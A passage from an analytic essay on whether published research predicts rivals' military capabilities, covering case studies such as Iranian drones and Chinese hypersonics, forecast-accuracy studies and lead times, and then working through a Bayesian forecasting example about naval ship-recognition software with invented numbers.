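The Strategist presents Iran's drones as a case that showed up early in ASPI's data. Iran ranked fourth in high-impact research on drones, swarming and collaborative robots for 2011–2015. It later became a major drone exporter, and by autumn 2022 Russia was using Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones against Ukraine. That was seven to eleven years after the papers, a plausible lead time.

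The papers are unlikely to explain the drones, though. Iran built its first military drones in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq, decades before the period ASPI counted. The Shahed-136 has a small piston engine and flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. Its main advantage is its low price, which lets an army launch large numbers. It did not need research on swarms or cooperating robots, although both subjects count toward Iran's rank. Iran may have had good aeronautical engineers who both wrote papers and designed weapons, in which case the rank was a fair sign of general skill. Showing a closer link between the papers and the drones would take evidence of shared staff, contracts or designs.

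When a country ranks high in several research fields, observers have several chances to find a success that matches its ranking. Iran is now in the top five in eight technologies. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of a visible success for reasons unrelated to the papers, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. Someone who picked out the match afterwards could therefore make a convincing case for a link more often than not.

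The Strategist's article contains a fairer test, though it doesn't present it as one. For the past decade Iran has ranked third in research on air-independent propulsion, which lets a submarine stay submerged for weeks, but no Iranian submarine is publicly known to use it.

### CSET's 2021 study, five years later

Murdick and colleagues published no dated forecasts, but their study of the Chinese security forces' papers implied that the PLA would keep working on target recognition and that the Rocket Force in particular wanted missiles that could find their targets and navigate on their own.

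The prediction about the PLA's aims has held up, as its later purchase requests, patent applications and radar data sets show. But an analyst could have made the same prediction without reading any Chinese papers, because missile designers have wanted better target recognition for decades. The American programme behind the MSTAR images, for example, dates from the 1990s.

The study gave little warning of the PLA's later demand for language models, which its papers predated. The correct score on capability is "unresolved", because no public test result or delivery record shows how well a Chinese missile in service recognises its target. The research may have reached the Rocket Force's weapons or may still be in the laboratory. This is unsurprising after only five years, since the stealth case took 21.

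### The cases compared

The table scores each case on the same questions. The number of years is the time from the papers' date to the outcome, or to when outsiders learned of it.

| Case | Conclusion from papers | Outcome | Years | Did the papers concern the technology used? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear physics | Physicists equal to the West's | Right, but drawn after the test | 9 | The physics, not the bomb design | Air samples revealed the test |
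| Particle-beam alarm | Weapon close to testing | Wrong | 15 to settle | No | Satellite images, misread |
| Soviet pulsed power | Large effort, probably some for weapons | Effort confirmed, no missile-stopping weapon | 11 to first visits | Yes | Visits in 1989 |
| Ufimtsev's theory | None about Soviet aircraft | United States fielded stealth | 21 | Yes | Not needed |
| Chinese batteries | China leads | Right | None; industry led already | Probably | Sales figures |
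| Chinese jet engines | China leads | Wrong for engines in service | Still behind in 2023 | Partly | Foreign engines on Chinese aircraft |
| Chinese hypersonics | China leads | Right, but drawn after the missile | None | Partly | Flight tests, tracked since 2014 |
| Iranian drones | Strong research | Major exporter | 7–11 | Mostly no | Drones in use since the 1980s |
| CSET's 2021 study | Strong interest in recognition | Right on aims, unresolved on capability | 5 so far | Yes | Requests to suppliers, patents |

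In these cases, open papers were a fairly good guide to effort and skill, but no analyst used them to predict a particular weapon that then entered service. The conclusions about Soviet physics, Chinese missiles and Iranian drones all came after the event, and the clearest forecast of a weapon, Keegan's, was wrong.

### Testing many forecasts at once

A fairer test checks every forecast on a list, including forgotten ones. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) did this for forecasts that various authors made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020, from guns and missiles to uncrewed systems and electronic warfare. Experts judged how accurate each forecast was, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about physical effects.

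That difference is encouraging for forecasting target recognition or autonomy. Information technology may be easier to forecast because computing improved at a steady rate for decades, while heat and materials limit engines and guns. But these forecasts relied on the judgement of people who followed military technology, so the study does not show that counting papers would work as well.

The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple rule would have done, such as assuming that current trends will continue. One way to adjust for this is

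skill = (A − B) / (1 − B),

where A is the forecasters' accuracy and B is the accuracy of the simple rule. If the rule had scored 0.5, the forecasters' skill would be 0.52, so they would have closed about half the distance between the rule and perfection. If it had scored 0.7, their skill would be only 0.2.

The study also reports that 89 percent of the forecasts named lines of research that either materialised or remain promising. That figure is generous, because it counts technologies that had still not arrived two decades later. An armed force that planned to have them by 2020 would have been disappointed. The study also appeared two years before 2020, the date it was checking.

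*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) repeats the result for NATO and argues that such forecasts can guide research spending. Kott and Perconti both formerly held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, so they know the subject well but have also worked for an institution that depends on such forecasts. Their study is still the best evidence that long-range forecasting of military technology is possible, because it scored a whole group of forecasts rather than a few chosen examples.

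The American intelligence agencies tried to automate part of the work. From 2011 their research agency, IARPA, ran a programme called FUSE (Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition). Its software searched the text and records of huge numbers of papers and patents, in several languages, for signs of emerging technical fields. Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later led CSET's study of the Chinese security forces.

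In 2016 a Columbia University team from the programme published tests of whether a program could predict which technical terms would become prominent. The tests used 3.8 million full articles and 48 million bibliographic records. The full text was more useful than the records alone, and combining the two worked best, which is a good reason to read papers instead of only counting them. But the team measured success by later publications, so the result shows that papers can help predict other papers. The experiment did not test whether they can predict a weapon in service.

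### Why the success stories mislead

People who defend a method usually start from successes and look back for the papers, which makes almost any method look good. Suppose analysts had tracked 1,000 combinations of country and technology for ten years, with the following invented results.

| | Weapon fielded within ten years | No weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong published research | 20 | 80 |
| Weak published research | 45 | 855 |

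Strong research is a useful sign here because it raises the chance of a weapon from 5 percent to 20 percent. But 80 of the 100 countries with strong research field no weapon, and 45 of the 65 weapons come from countries with weak research. A report could describe only the 20 successes and leave out these false alarms and missed weapons.

The published cases can't show how often readings of open research were right. Nobody in 2011 listed every country that ranked in the top five of any field and then checked them all. The US Air Force translated many Soviet technical works, but people retell the story of Ufimtsev's because it led to an aircraft, and they have no such story to tell about the works that led to nothing.

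Hindsight also changes how people read the papers. Readers who know about the bomb notice Flerov's measurement among thousands of others, and readers who know about the Shahed see a rank of fourth as a warning. Readers at the time had to choose among many fields in which some country ranked fourth. Keegan's team had a related problem, because they decided what the site was for and then found papers to fit.

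Keegan's error is famous because he took it to the press and a president had to answer him. Other analysts make errors in classified reports that may never be released. Some successes probably remain secret too, because an agency that learned something valuable from a rival's journals would want the rival to keep publishing.

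## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Nobody knows how often past readings of open research were right, but an analyst can still make a forecast that others can check. The procedure has five steps:

1. State a question that names a capability, an armed force and a date.
2. Choose a starting probability before looking at the new evidence.
3. List the signs to expect if the answer is yes, and those to expect if it is no.
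4. Look for the signs and adjust the probability for each one.
5. Write down the result, the reasons for it and what would change it.

Several of these steps need judgement as well as counting. Probasco and Schoeberl write that data alone can't predict scientific revolutions, and that technology forecasts have generally done better when they combined numbers with human judgement.

### A question that someone can settle

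A good forecast question is whether, by 31 December 2029, the navy of country X will field software that identifies warship types in satellite images. Asking whether the navy "can recognise ships from space" is too vague, because trained staff with good satellite pictures can already do this by eye. The analyst also has to define what would count as a yes, which here could be routine use by a unit outside the test organisation, as shown by an official statement, a maintenance contract or two independent reports.

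A navy may keep such a system secret, so the analyst can forecast both whether the navy will field it and whether this will be publicly confirmed by the deadline. If the navy has a 25 percent chance of fielding the system, and outsiders would then have a 60 percent chance of learning of it by the deadline, the chance of public confirmation is 15 percent. The second forecast is the one people can score at the deadline.

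### How long research takes to reach a weapon

The starting probability depends partly on lead times. The best-known American evidence on these is the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), a Pentagon study of 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft. Teams of specialists identified what each system used that its predecessor lacked, then traced each advance back to when someone had the idea and first showed that it could work. They found 710 such events.

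Basic research aimed at a particular problem reached weapons development about nine years after it was conceived. Some undirected basic research took 20 years or more. In an earlier summary, Sherwin et al. reported that the delay was often 5 to 10 years even for highly applied research. These figures measure the time until engineers used the result, so troops received the weapon later.

The teams started from weapons that existed, so the study did not measure how much research led nowhere. They also looked only at advances made after the Second World War, which left out the longest delays. The National Science Foundation commissioned a rival study that covered a longer period and attributed a much larger role to undirected science.

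People who used an idea learned of it from published reports in 53 percent of the scientific events but only 21 percent of the design events. In the other 79 percent of design events, they learned of it through personal contact. An outsider reading journals therefore sees less as the work gets closer to a weapon. The teams also estimated that taking a typical advance from first demonstration to readiness cost about 15 times as much as the demonstration.

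Even the engineers misjudged how close they were. Officials began developing the Lance missile after assurances that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but 41 percent of the advances the teams traced for it came after development had started.

Lyons, Chait and Long (2006), in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, repeated the exercise for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Most of the 134 events they identified involved technology at readiness level 4 or below when work on it began, though they warn that their data are poorly suited to this question. They concluded that fitting the parts together mattered as much as developing them.

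Weapons still take a long time to develop. Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon also has a faster route that should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 had immature technology when they started.

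Patents offer a way to follow research on a larger scale. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in *The dual frontier*, compared 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research articles. Of the articles that had been cited, 80 percent connected to a later patent through a chain of citations, typically two to four links long. A direct citation is one link, so most of these connections are indirect. The number of links does not measure the years between an article and a patent.

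In *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Whitehair and Johnson (2026) looked for American patents that cited papers from 2010–2015 acknowledging funding from DARPA or the research offices of the army, navy and air force. Defence contractors accounted for between 25 and 27.5 percent of the patent citations, with little difference between the four funders.

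Whitehair and Johnson count any company that held a direct Pentagon contract in those years as a defence contractor, so their count may include firms that sell mostly to civilians. Their results show who used the research, but not how long it took or whether anything reached a military unit. An analyst could apply the method to another country's radar papers, but would also need that country's patents, since an arms manufacturer may file only at home.

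### Why software may be faster, and what may not speed up

AI software can spread much faster than a new missile because copying it costs almost nothing and an armed force can install it on computers and sensors it already owns. Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The Pentagon now aims to deploy models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must report deployment speeds every month, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the Pentagon's generative AI portal had almost 1.7 million users by July.

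Commercial models have also reached combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the war with Iran made clear that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting". Software development may speed up as well. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the new procedures took effect in September.

Testing still takes time, even for a finished product meant for unclassified work. In June, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported the planned launch date. The product arrived nearly two months late, on 31 August, "after months of security testing", according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

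Software that identifies warships needs harder tests. Suppose a navy wants to be 95 percent confident that its program detects a given class of destroyer at least 95 percent of the time. The program must detect the destroyer in 59 independent sightings without a miss, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A rival may have only a few ships of its newest class, and 59 pictures of one ship in the same harbour aren't 59 independent tests.

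Data problems can also delay a project. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War gave the armed services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data. A Pentagon memo had already required these catalogues in May 2021, so the repeated order suggests that the services had not fully complied in nearly five years.

Troops also have to learn how to use a system and when to distrust it. GAO reports that thousands of the US Army's augmented-vision headsets are going into storage, so delivery doesn't guarantee use. Lyons and his co-authors found that off-the-shelf technology is "rarely fully ready for use in the force".

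The slow stages limit how much time a project can save by writing software faster. Suppose a project needs one year to write the software, two to collect data, two to test and one to train crews. Cutting the writing to a month shortens the project from six years to about five.

### A worked example with invented numbers

An analyst wants a starting probability that country X's navy will field its ship-recognition software within three years. The past cases can't supply one because people remembered them for their outcomes, but lead times give a rough figure. If laboratory results took nine years on average to reach service, and those not yet in service had the same chance of arriving each year, the chance of arrival within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28 percent. If only a third of such projects ever reach service, the chance falls to about 9 percent. Project Hindsight's nine-year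 figure doesn't include the time to fielding, but software may move faster, so the analyst starts at 10 percent.

Each new sign then changes the odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if yes) / (chance of the sign if no).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the navy's institutes start publishing many more papers on ship recognition. The analyst thinks the chance of such a surge is 60 percent if the navy will field the software by the deadline and 20 percent if it won't, so the ratio is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25 percent probability.

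Procurement notices for ship-recognition software then appear. The analyst estimates that such notices had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the answer is yes and a 20 percent chance if it is no, which makes them 4 times as likely under yes. The odds of yes therefore rise to 12 to 9, a probability of 57 percent.

The likelihood ratios are the weakest part of the calculation. The analyst can estimate how often a surge in papers occurs when no system follows by counting surges in other navies' papers, including those of navies that fielded nothing. If a new public method increased publication everywhere, the ratio should be close to 1. It also helps if two people estimate the ratios separately before comparing them.

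### When two signs come from one programme

The calculation multiplied 3 by 4, which is correct only if the two signs are independent once we know whether the navy will field the system, and they may not be. Suppose the navy's research office runs an experiment that will never leave the laboratory. It posts notices to buy software, and the university that wins the contract publishes papers about the software. The same experiment then produces both signs, although the navy will field nothing.

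If the navy will field the software, and the signs are independent in that case, the probability that both appear is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. If it won't, independence would give 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, and a combined ratio of 12. But if 80 percent of the surges without a later system come from experiments that also lead to notices, both signs appear 16 percent of the time. The combined ratio is then 48 / 16, or 3, so the notices add nothing and the probability stays at 25 percent.

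The table shows how far the answer moves under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Combined ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent signs, ratios of 3 and 4 | 12 | 57% |
| Both ratios halved | 3 | 25% |
| One programme behind both signs | 3 | 25% |
| One programme, and ratios halved | 1.5 | 14% |
| Independent signs, starting at 5 percent | 12 | 39% |
| Independent signs, starting at 20 percent | 12 | 75% |

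The analyst can check for a shared source by comparing the names, contract numbers and dates in the papers and notices. Evidence from a different part of the navy, such as a training course for the sailors who would use the software, would be more useful than another paper.

The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. A navy that will meet the deadline should start sea trials by the second year. Suppose the analyst has a 40 percent chance of seeing no trial by then if the navy will meet the deadline, and a 95 percent chance if it won't. Seeing none lowers the probability that it will from 25 to 12 percent, provided the absence passes the same checks as a gap in journal publications.

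When the date arrives, the analyst can score the forecast with the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. If the navy fields nothing, a forecast of 57 percent scores 0.32 and one of 25 percent scores 0.06. One score is weak evidence of accuracy because unlikely events sometimes happen, so the analyst needs the average over dozens of forecasts.

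### Wording the result

Words alone convey probabilities badly. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

American intelligence agencies follow a directive, ICD 203, that assigns probability ranges to words such as "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent) and "likely" (55 to 80 percent). Under the directive, analysts should also keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that the event happens, while confidence depends on the quality of the evidence behind the estimate. An analyst can have high confidence in a 50 percent chance, as with a coin toss, or low confidence in a 90 percent chance.

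A report on the navy of country X might read:

The navy is unlikely (about 25 percent) to field software that identifies warship types in satellite images by 31 December 2029. Confidence is low, because the papers and procurement notices may come from one experiment. No public source shows a sea trial, a delivery to a unit or an error rate at sea. A contract to maintain the software in service would raise the estimate above 50 percent.

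The third sentence lists the missing evidence so that readers don't take silence about trials as a sign that they went well. The last sentence describes what the next analyst should look for.

The report should also avoid "ahead" and "behind" unless it states the measure. "China is ahead in remote sensing" could refer to papers, satellites or the time it takes to get an image to a missile crew. Giving each country's share of the journal papers and the years covered lets readers check the claim without inviting conclusions about the two countries' armed forces.

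### What each error costs

Overestimating a rival wastes money and can start or speed up an arms race. In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed the Soviet Union was opening a large lead in long-range missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its own force and had more long-range missiles than the United States by about 1970, although the Cuban missile crisis and other pressures also drove that expansion.

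Underestimating a rival leaves crews unprepared. Japan entered the Second World War with an oxygen-fuelled torpedo that had several times the range of American ones. At the Battle of Tassafaronga in November 1942, Japanese destroyers used it to hit four American cruisers, sinking one, and nearly 400 Americans died. The American commander thought the destroyers had been too far away, so he concluded that submarines had probably fired the torpedoes.

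A simple rule helps to weigh the two errors. Preparing makes sense if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the rival will have the capability, L is the loss that preparation would prevent and C is its cost. Suppose decoys and drills in radio silence cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $1 billion. They are worth buying at any probability above 10 percent, so the navy's opponent should buy them whether the forecast is 14 or 57 percent. A new class of missile that costs $5 billion and would prevent a loss of $10 billion is worth buying only above 50 percent. That decision depends on whether the two signs were independent.

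The rule treats p as fixed, but the rival may respond to the preparations. If country X sees its opponent building anti-ship missiles, its navy has a stronger reason to finish the software. Decoys and drills are less likely to provoke that response.
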